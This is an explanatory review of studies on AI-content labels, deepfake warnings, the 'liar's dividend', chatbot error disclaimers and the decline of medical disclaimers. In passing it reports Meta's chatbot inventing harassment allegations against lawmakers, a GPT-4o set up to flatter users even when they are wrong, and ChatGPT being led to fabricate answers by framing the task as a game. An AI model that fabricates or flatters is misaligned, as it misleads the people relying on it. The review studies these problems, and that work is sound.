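For text, a correct harm-based label lowers belief in false items more than an origin label does, and it leaves accurate AI-written items unlabeled. But fact-checkers can't check most posts, while software can apply an origin label instantly if the file still carries its AI marker.

A platform could put a small, clearly explained origin label on AI-made content and a separate, more prominent warning on anything fact-checkers have found false. Altay and Gilardi note that combining the labels might strengthen the warning or confuse people, but their experiments did not test this. The origin label would still lower belief in accurate text somewhat, though explaining what the AI did could reduce that loss if people read the explanation.

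## Warnings about fake images and videos

A video can settle an argument about what a politician said only if people believe it is real. Deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, give viewers a reason to doubt real footage too. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

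### Telling voters about deepfakes

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2020 to find out whether warning Americans about deepfakes helps them spot fakes or makes them doubt all political videos. For the first, an actor played a fictional politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The researchers then made a deepfake of the speech by laying a computer-generated version of the actor's face over his real one.

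The 1,396 participants each watched one of the two videos. About half of them first read a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said". The warning was general and did not specify whether the video was fake. At the end of the survey, participants rated from −3 to 3 how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

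The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video, a difference that could easily be chance. It therefore made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart. People who saw no warning couldn't tell them apart either.

The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican, and all watched a real clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to "preserve and protect a woman's right to choose", an unusual position for his party. Half saw the same warning, which raised their average rating by 0.26 points.

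| Video | Called it a deepfake, no warning | Called it a deepfake, after warning | Denied it was a deepfake, no warning | Denied it was a deepfake, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | 24.2% | 35.4% | 43.7% | 25.7% |
| Real clip of Romney | 24.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.8% |

The doubt also affected what people believed about Romney. People who had seen the warning were 14 percentage points less likely to answer "true" when asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, although everyone had just watched him say so.

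The effect on the Romney clip was 4% of the rating scale, about the same as the effect of Clayton's general warning on true headlines. The effect on the real video of the actor was 12%, three times as large. By the break-even formula, the warning in the first experiment would do more good than harm only if more than roughly 60% of political videos were deepfakes.

Warnings may cause less scepticism outside a survey than they did in these experiments. A warning directly above a video looks like a hint about that video. Someone who hears about deepfakes on the news and sees a clip of a politician the next day gets no such hint. The researchers also chose speeches that would surprise people, and viewers may be less ready to doubt a politician who says what they expect. But most people hear about deepfakes many times, and Ternovski and colleagues point out that repeated warnings might cause more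 scepticism than a single one.

### Tests with newer videos

The closest later test gave a different result. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed 275 Americans a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake version with another actor's face. Before watching, some participants read "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" and a short explanation. Everyone then rated, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake.

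| Video | Guilty, no warning | Guilty, after general warning | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, after general warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The general warning made people less sure that the official was guilty, although it did not make them more likely to think that the real video was fake. Perhaps they decided that a secretly filmed clip was weak evidence even if it was probably real. That caution could be sensible when convincing fakes exist, but it still means that they relied less on accurate evidence.

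Guilt ratings fell twice as much for the deepfake as for the real video, which might suggest that the warning helped people tell the two apart. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the reported test results suggest that the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. It would also be odd for people to discount the deepfake more when they rated it as barely more likely to be fake.

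Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a specific label describing the video as "identified and flagged as a deepfake" on both the fake and the real video. In the bribery experiment, people who saw this label wrongly applied to the real video gave it a deepfake rating of 0.97, and their guilt rating was 1.29. In a later experiment with 223 people in Britain, the same label had no significant effect on belief in a real video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The tainted truth effect may therefore extend to video, but not reliably.

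Correct labels on deepfakes only partly remove the videos' effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed people in Britain an AI-generated video of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A label calling the video a likely deepfake reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the labelled video still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did. All the videos in this experiment were fake, so it can't show how such labels affect trust in real ones.

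Nobody appears to have repeated Ternovski's test of a general warning using both real footage and the latest synthetic video. There is little reason to expect the warning to help people more now. A warning can make people look harder, but that won't help if they can't see any difference between real and fake videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports no reliable difference between people's responses to real and deepfake videos in their judgements, brain activity or eye movements.

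The eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that people's gaze did not depend on whether a video was real. The researchers argue that people search for anomalies once they know a video might be fake, so awareness of AI video could affect how they watch all videos, including real ones.

### Mistaking a real photograph for AI

Many people are suspicious of real images even when nobody has warned them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 UK adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site where academics write. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of each group saw a line under the image that credited the photographer or identified the image as AI-generated.

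Readers then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter. Only afterwards did the researchers ask them whether the image had been AI-generated.

| Image | Readers who said it was AI-generated | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

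The credit and the label corrected few mistakes. More than two-fifths of readers thought the real photograph was AI-generated even with the photographer's name beneath it, and nearly half of those shown the AI label said the image was not AI-generated. Most of the readers who answered wrongly probably hadn't noticed the credit or label, or had forgotten it. Many answers may also have been guesses because the question had no "unsure" option, so the figures don't mean that almost half of readers seriously suspected the real photograph.

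Neither the AI image nor the label measurably changed how many people wanted the newsletter, but readers who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want it than those who thought it was real. Adena and colleagues report a similar gap in ratings of the outlet's quality. Both gaps appeared even among people who had seen the real photograph.

Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behaviour, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first seems, because they randomly assigned only the images and labels, not people's beliefs. Readers who disliked the article or already distrusted the outlet might have been more likely both to refuse the newsletter and to say that the image was AI-generated.

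The paper also reports that the AI image increased demand among people who misjudged the image's origin and reduced it among people who judged correctly. Both results again reflect the gap between people who trusted the image and people who didn't. People who misjudged the AI image thought it was real, while people who misjudged the photograph thought it was AI. Among people who judged correctly, these beliefs were reversed.

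To better isolate the effect of believing that an image is AI-generated, Adena and colleagues used the label on the AI image, which they had assigned at random and which made people more likely to say the image was AI-generated. The results suggest that this belief lowers the outlet's perceived quality. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

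Labels on text also lower trust in accurate articles, but here the possible harm came from readers suspecting AI use without being prompted by a label. A news organisation that never uses AI images could still lose readers who think it does, and a photo credit in small type would do little to prevent that.

### A quiz that raised doubts and kept subscribers

Doubt about images in general might make people rely more on an outlet they already trust, because readers who can't tell which pictures online are real have more reason to get their news from someone who checks. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, and used its data to follow what readers did after the experiment.

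In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated, and had to say which was AI-generated by choosing "left", "right", "both" or "none". On average they got 28% right, barely better than the 25% expected from random answers. The control group had to name the countries where real photographs were taken, and got 88% right.

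The AI quiz raised people's concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The overall drop was 0.05 standard deviations, although Campante and colleagues had estimated it at 0.1 in a 2025 version of the paper. Trust in the newspaper fell by only 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3.

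Yet the same people used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 readers whom the researchers could track, daily visits to its pages rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the control group. That is about one extra visit per person every nine days. The effect then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day.

The effect on subscriptions was larger. After five months, about 3% of the treatment group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the control group. That is nearly a third fewer cancellations, but a difference of fewer than 40 people. It is also a little strange that a four-minute quiz would affect cancellations months after its effect on visits had faded. In September and October 2025, the newspaper ran a larger trial of a similar idea, a quiz on deepfake videos, with about 150,000 subscribers. The trial's registration, *Information Interventions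 about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), lists no results.

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how trust in an outlet can fall while its use rises. Readers want accurate information, so they prefer outlets whose reports contain less error. AI fakes add Δ to the uncertainty around an ordinary outlet's reports but only αΔ for a trustworthy outlet, where α is between 0 and 1 because the trustworthy outlet can catch some of the fakes. Readers then trust both outlets less, but the gap between them widens. If α is small enough, demand for the trustworthy outlet rises even though readers trust it less than before.

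The experiment supports this for people who already liked the newspaper. Visits rose among heavy readers but did not change among light readers, so there is no sign that doubt leads people with weaker ties to a trusted outlet to visit it more. The researchers didn't track visits to other outlets, so they can't show whether people moved away from less reliable ones.

Another possible explanation is that readers appreciated the quiz and gave the newspaper credit for it. The control group also took a quiz, so entertainment alone can't explain the result, but their quiz was much easier and taught them nothing about spotting fakes. A warning from a government or a social media company might benefit the newspaper less.

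A survey in February 2026, with a smaller and different sample, found no lasting difference in concern or trust. But it could hardly have detected a small loss of trust, because almost everyone gave the newspaper the highest possible rating.

These results show why a survey question about trust is a poor guide to whether people will abandon accurate news. The researchers never asked people to judge particular true and false stories, so the quiz could still have made them less likely to believe accurate ones. A subscriber could read the newspaper more while doubting more of its photographs.

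### Politicians who call true reports fake

If people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a true report as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend." The doubt can also start with the public. Ternovski and colleagues note that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake.

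*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

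Both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when used against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Schiff and colleagues later asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% believed it when the politician had not responded, compared with about 36% after a denial. The denials did not measurably lower trust in the media compared with silence.

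Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, which came from the version that blamed opponents in the November 2022 test. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have become more aware of deepfakes by then, or that the recent election had made them more partisan.

It isn't clear how much the liar's dividend depends on people's fear of fakes. Politicians could deny scandals long before people had heard of deepfakes, and in one experiment, calling a scandal story misinformation didn't win significantly more support than simply denying it, though it did win more than apologising.

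Calling a real video fake had more success in a newer experiment. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. People who read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read an apology. They were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the clip. But no group saw the politician stay silent, so some or all of the difference may be because the apology, which confirms the accusation, lowered the ratings.

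No published experiment appears to show that warnings make people more likely to believe a false claim that a real video is fake. Ternovski and colleagues argue that people could use information about deepfakes to dismiss real videos, but their experiments included no such denials. Schiff and Grohmann and their colleagues tested denials without warnings. A direct test would show people a real video, vary whether they saw a warning beforehand and whether they saw a denial, and measure whether the denial had a larger effect after a warning.

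The indirect evidence is mixed. Ternovski's warning alone made people doubt a real video, so it could plausibly make a denial more believable. But the share of Schiff's participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the denial that appealed to general uncertainty still did not work against video evidence. Some people may accept a denial without any warning. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from 2020 in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence for it.

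## Chatbot warnings that answers may be wrong

A chatbot's disclaimer is a general warning, like the message that made people doubt both real and fake videos in Ternovski's experiments. But the disclaimer stays on the screen, so a regular user may see it hundreds of times, usually beside a correct answer. If it made people even slightly less willing to use accurate answers, the total loss could be large. There is little experimental evidence that short disclaimers do this, and most seem to have no effect. Longer or more pointed warnings have larger effects, though not always the intended ones.

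### The notices users see

The ChatGPT notice that researchers have most often tested is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An earlier version, from September 2023, was slightly more specific and mentioned inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts" (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024, *Fakes of Varying Shades*).

Some chatbots have a less visible warning. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. Few users are likely to see it there. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Wu et al., 2023) cites a study of a fitness app in which people rarely read privacy notices behind a link.

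Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers give companies limited protection from lawsuits. They point to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also put a warning in the answer itself, but on medical questions they now do so much less often than in 2022. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted the answers that included a statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share was 26.3% for the one model from 2022 and averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

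The starting figure describes only GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even in 2022, that model gave a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety, where a mistake can be dangerous, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

For questions about medical images, the paper reports a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit its results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. That would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

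Users may still get warnings that these figures leave out. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so they could not count notices shown on the chatbots' screens. The newest models they tested came out in early 2025, so the study can't show what current ones do.

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who did not take part in the study, suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win more trust as they compete for users. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes him as saying that people generally trust AI too much on health questions.

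Another possibility is that the models needed fewer disclaimers. For medical images, models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. But when a model is more accurate, a general warning can prevent less harm and could lead people to doubt more correct answers. The study counted disclaimers and did not test their effect on patients, so it can't show whether people are worse off without them.

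### New York's vetoed bill

New York nearly required a disclaimer by law. In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, and two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill. City & State (2024), which first reported the false allegations, described an early version of the bill with penalties of up to $100,000.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously" display a notice that its outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty was up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, so a company that failed to notify a million users could in theory have owed $1 billion.

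The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. She objected that it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might violate federal free-speech protections by covering artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Vanel told Campbell that he hopes to reach a compromise with the governor's office next year.

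The bill would mainly have made other chatbots display the kind of notice ChatGPT already displays. It would have done little about the incident that inspired it, because someone who reads an allegation against a politician beneath the words "may be inaccurate" still doesn't know whether the allegation is true.

### Medical students and "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The most direct test of ChatGPT's notice, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), found no effect on people's decisions. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students read three patient descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, each student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other and could then switch. About half of the students saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback.

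Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the switching rate, to about 8%, or doubled it, to about 32%.

The students were also sceptical to begin with. On average, they gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments of this kind. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. A patient with no medical training might trust the advice more, so a warning could have a larger effect.

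The experiment can't show whether the students were right to keep their diagnoses. The researchers deliberately made each case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so switching could have been either over-reliance or good judgement.

### Rejecting correct advice

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment in Estonia which found that a warning can backfire. The researchers asked pupils in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles with help from ChatGPT, which gave correct answers to four and wrong answers to the other four. Some pupils first read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The others read a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes.

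Pupils who read the longer text rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the control group. They accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. So the text made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers, but it didn't clearly help them reject wrong ones.

However, only 36 pupils took part, 19 of whom read the longer text. The increase in rejected correct answers was about 0.7 puzzles per pupil. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, apparently without applying a similar rule to the control group. Removing the least attentive pupils from only one group undermines the random assignment, and in a sample this small it could change the result.

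The experiment's measure of rejection is also flawed. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they had to solve the puzzle themselves, choosing from options that no longer included ChatGPT's answer. So when ChatGPT was right, a pupil who just wanted to work the puzzle out, perhaps to check ChatGPT's answer, was counted as rejecting correct advice and could not choose the right answer. The longer text encouraged careful use of ChatGPT, so some of the apparent under-reliance may have been pupils trying to check its answers.

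The result is a reason to test warnings on correct advice, but poor evidence about the one-line disclaimers on chatbots, because pupils spent more than four minutes on the longer text. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### A disclaimer that helped on one task

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 400 Americans. They answered two logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again, earning a small bonus for good answers. For about 100 of them, the advice ended with a one-sentence reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might not know the full context.

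On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. On the jars, they accepted less of both, although those changes could be due to chance. The table compares these results with those from Estonia. The last column shows how the share of correct decisions about whether to accept advice would change if one piece of advice in ten were wrong.

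| Task | Correct advice accepted, without and with warning | Wrong advice accepted, without and with warning | Net change in correct decisions if 10% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions (Bo) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | about +6 points |
| Jars (Bo) | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | about −5 points |
| Maths puzzles (Puppart and Aru) | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% | about −15 points |

In the jar task, "correct" advice means advice closer to the truth than the person's first guess, and "accepted" means the person moved more than halfway towards it. If these estimates are right, a disclaimer on the jar task would help only if more than about 43% of the advice were wrong. For the maths puzzles, more than about 71% would have to be wrong.

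Both of Bo's rows leave out cases where the person already agreed with the chatbot. The remaining cases probably include a higher share of wrong advice than chatbot answers in general, because people who know the right answer disagree mainly with mistakes. The last column may therefore overstate the losses for a chatbot that is wrong a tenth of the time overall.

The evidence for an improvement on the logic questions is weak. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.04, and the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks with several measures, so one result like this could easily occur by chance. Neither the rise for correct advice nor the fall for wrong advice was clearly significant on its own. Although people made better decisions about the advice, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the control group's.

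Still, the result shows that warnings don't always make people use correct advice less. The results may have differed between the tasks because people can follow a logical argument and find the flaw in it, but have no good way to check an estimate of 800 jellybeans. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction on the logic questions to interrupt people's habit of accepting the advice.

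*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes an earlier test of disclaimers by some of the same researchers in a real university course. They gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment. On the first question, the tutor often gave poor explanations, and after using it, students' average marks fell while their confidence rose. Of the students whose tutor ended each reply with a reminder to double-check, 42% kept their original answer, compared with 36% of the others. The researchers conclude that the reminders may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. But because the tutor did poorly on this question, the experiment can't show whether the same reminders would put students off good advice.

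### A warning that left belief in correct answers intact

Nahar and colleagues provide the best evidence that a general warning about chatbot errors can lower belief in wrong answers without lowering belief in correct ones. They showed 419 Americans ChatGPT's answers to 18 everyday questions. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. For one question, the subtle fabrication replaced the correct word "white" with "pale violet hue", and the obvious one replaced it with "a brilliant shade of neon green". About half the participants saw a warning based on ChatGPT's 2023 notice with every answer. All participants rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

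| Answers | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of fabrication and had no measurable effect on ratings of correct answers, whereas Clayton's general warning about fake news also lowered ratings of true headlines. This may be because the chatbot questions covered everyday subjects. People know something about these, so a warning that makes them think harder gives them a chance of noticing that neon green is wrong. They have no such chance with a headline about an unfamiliar event or with a convincing deepfake. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their educated, technologically aware participants may have been better than most people at spotting errors.

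Real chatbot errors may be harder to spot than the fabrications in the experiment, which the researchers had to trick ChatGPT into producing by presenting the task as a game. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong. If a chatbot were wrong only a tenth of the time, a drop of little more than 0.02 points in the ratings of correct answers would cancel the warning's benefit, and the experiment could not have detected a drop that small.

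The warning also did not make people less likely to click "like" or "share" on fabricated answers, so it affected their beliefs more than their behavior.

### Less trust in the chatbot, same influence

A warning can lower people's opinion of a chatbot without making them less likely to believe its errors. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated how far they agreed with statements about the policy and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

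In the first experiment, some participants saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. The disclaimer had no measurable effect on their trust in AI or on how much the article influenced them. Before the article, others read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can absorb human biases and make things up. This passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who read no warning.

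The second experiment used a longer passage, which again lowered trust in AI. The passage may also have slightly reduced the misleading article's influence, but that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A correction after the article, which told readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, did reduce its influence. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the correction works better. Only the passage and correction together brought readers' views back to about the level of people who had never read the article.

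Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. This fits Nahar's and Bo's experiments, where warnings seemed to help most when people could judge the answer for themselves. But nobody in Spearing's experiments read an accurate AI-written article about the policy, so we don't know whether lower trust would have made people reject good arguments or had as little effect on those as on the bad ones.

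*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different fault, sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

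One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the conversation:

- The basic banner stated that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The sycophancy banner warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no measurable effect on any outcome, which suggests that laws that only require a chatbot to identify itself as AI may do little. The other two banners made people see the chatbot as less objective and trust it less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. But none of the banners measurably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

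The gap between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title implies. The sycophancy and impact banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11 for both). Only the second drop was statistically significant, and only barely.

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a banner had failed to reduce the chatbot's influence only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Of the four comparisons for the sycophancy and impact banners, only the impact banner's effect on willingness to make amends met that standard. The banners didn't do much to protect people, but they may have helped a little.

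Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling the banners did not change. If they are right, the result may not carry over to ordinary factual mistakes, such as a false date, because these don't make anyone feel understood. They leave open whether warnings about mistakes have the same weakness.

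### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting, checking and relying, which helps explain why telling people that AI makes mistakes can have such different results. The warning may not create any new doubt, as seems to have happened with the medical students. It may create doubt that has no further effect, as with Spearing's readers, who trusted AI less but still absorbed the article's argument. Or people may act on the doubt without checking, and so reject correct answers along with wrong ones. Checking doesn't always help either, since people can look for an error and miss it.

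Few of the experiments gave people a realistic chance to check the answers. Bo's participants could not ask the chatbot follow-up questions, and the researchers told them not to consult other sources. The Estonian pupils saw only a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. These experiments are therefore a reasonable test of the first half of ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but hardly test the second, "Check important info." A user at home can look up a drug dose in a minute. If the notice prompts even a few people to do that, it could be useful without changing how people respond to advice in a laboratory.

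No effect is the most likely of the three outcomes for the short notice that ChatGPT users see. Two experiments that used its exact wording found no measurable effect on trust or decisions, though both could have missed a small one. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covered.

A warning that explains what is wrong with AI will most likely lower people's trust in it but change its influence on them very little, since this happened in both of Spearing's experiments and in Ibrahim's much larger one. This could mislead a company or a lawmaker, because a survey would show users becoming more cautious while their decisions stayed about the same.

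The effect that would matter most is people ignoring correct advice, because most of a good chatbot's answers are correct, but this effect has the least evidence. The only significant result comes from an Estonian experiment with 36 pupils, which used a text much longer than any disclaimer. There are hints of the same problem in Bo's jar experiment, but Nahar's experiment, with more than ten times as many people as the Estonian one, found no sign of it in people's beliefs.

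### Seeing the same notice every day

People stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. Wu and colleagues describe research on computer security warnings in which repetition reduced both attention and activity in the part of the brain that processes images. Attention recovered after a period without the warning, and changing the warning's appearance also helped.

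People seem likely to pay less attention to a standing disclaimer over time, since it has the same words in the same place whether the answer is right or wrong. Bo and colleagues accept that the benefit they found might not last, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. None of these experiments followed people who saw the same standing disclaimer for months. Many participants had also presumably seen ChatGPT's notice before they took part, so the control groups may already have learned what they could from it.

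Asking users whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor way to find out. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar had 52 people read short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without, and rate from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.26 for passages with a banner at the top and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. Todkar also reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and that one said it increased their confidence in the information. This would be a fourth way for a warning to go wrong, but the evidence so far is a few comments in a small survey.

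Warnings that appear only when something seems wrong should be harder to ignore. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to review each chatbot reply and highlight passages that may be invented, overconfident or flattering. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users tried it in their everyday conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, and one wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But this awareness did not always lead to a detectable change in how they used the chatbots.

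Habituation limits a disclaimer's harms as well as its benefits, because people won't reject a correct answer over a notice they don't read. But Wu and colleagues warn that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. Someone used to ignoring "ChatGPT can make mistakes" might then miss a warning about a particular answer that is wrong.

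## Whether distrust spreads to other AI systems and news outlets

Learning that one AI system has failed could make people doubt other AI systems, or the news outlets an AI answer cites. Experiments show that doubt does spread from one AI system to another, at least within a single survey. There is much less evidence that it spreads to news outlets.

### From one government algorithm to another

In 2016, an algorithm used by the state of Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, showed 205 Americans a news article about the case. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or, in the second group, another person) working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the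 algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

This was one of 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. The researchers use the term "algorithmic transference" for people's tendency to generalise more from one failed algorithm to another than from one failed official to another. In the main experiments, the gap was about 0.5 to 1 point (0.32 to 0.65 standard deviations). It was 0.51 points in a nationally representative sample and 0.52 points among people who worked or had trained in technology.

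Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. On average, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. The effect did not vary with participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge. In another experiment, some participants read a note saying that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. Their rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 without the note and 4.45 for a person. The note was close to an instruction not to generalise, so a subtler one might have less effect.

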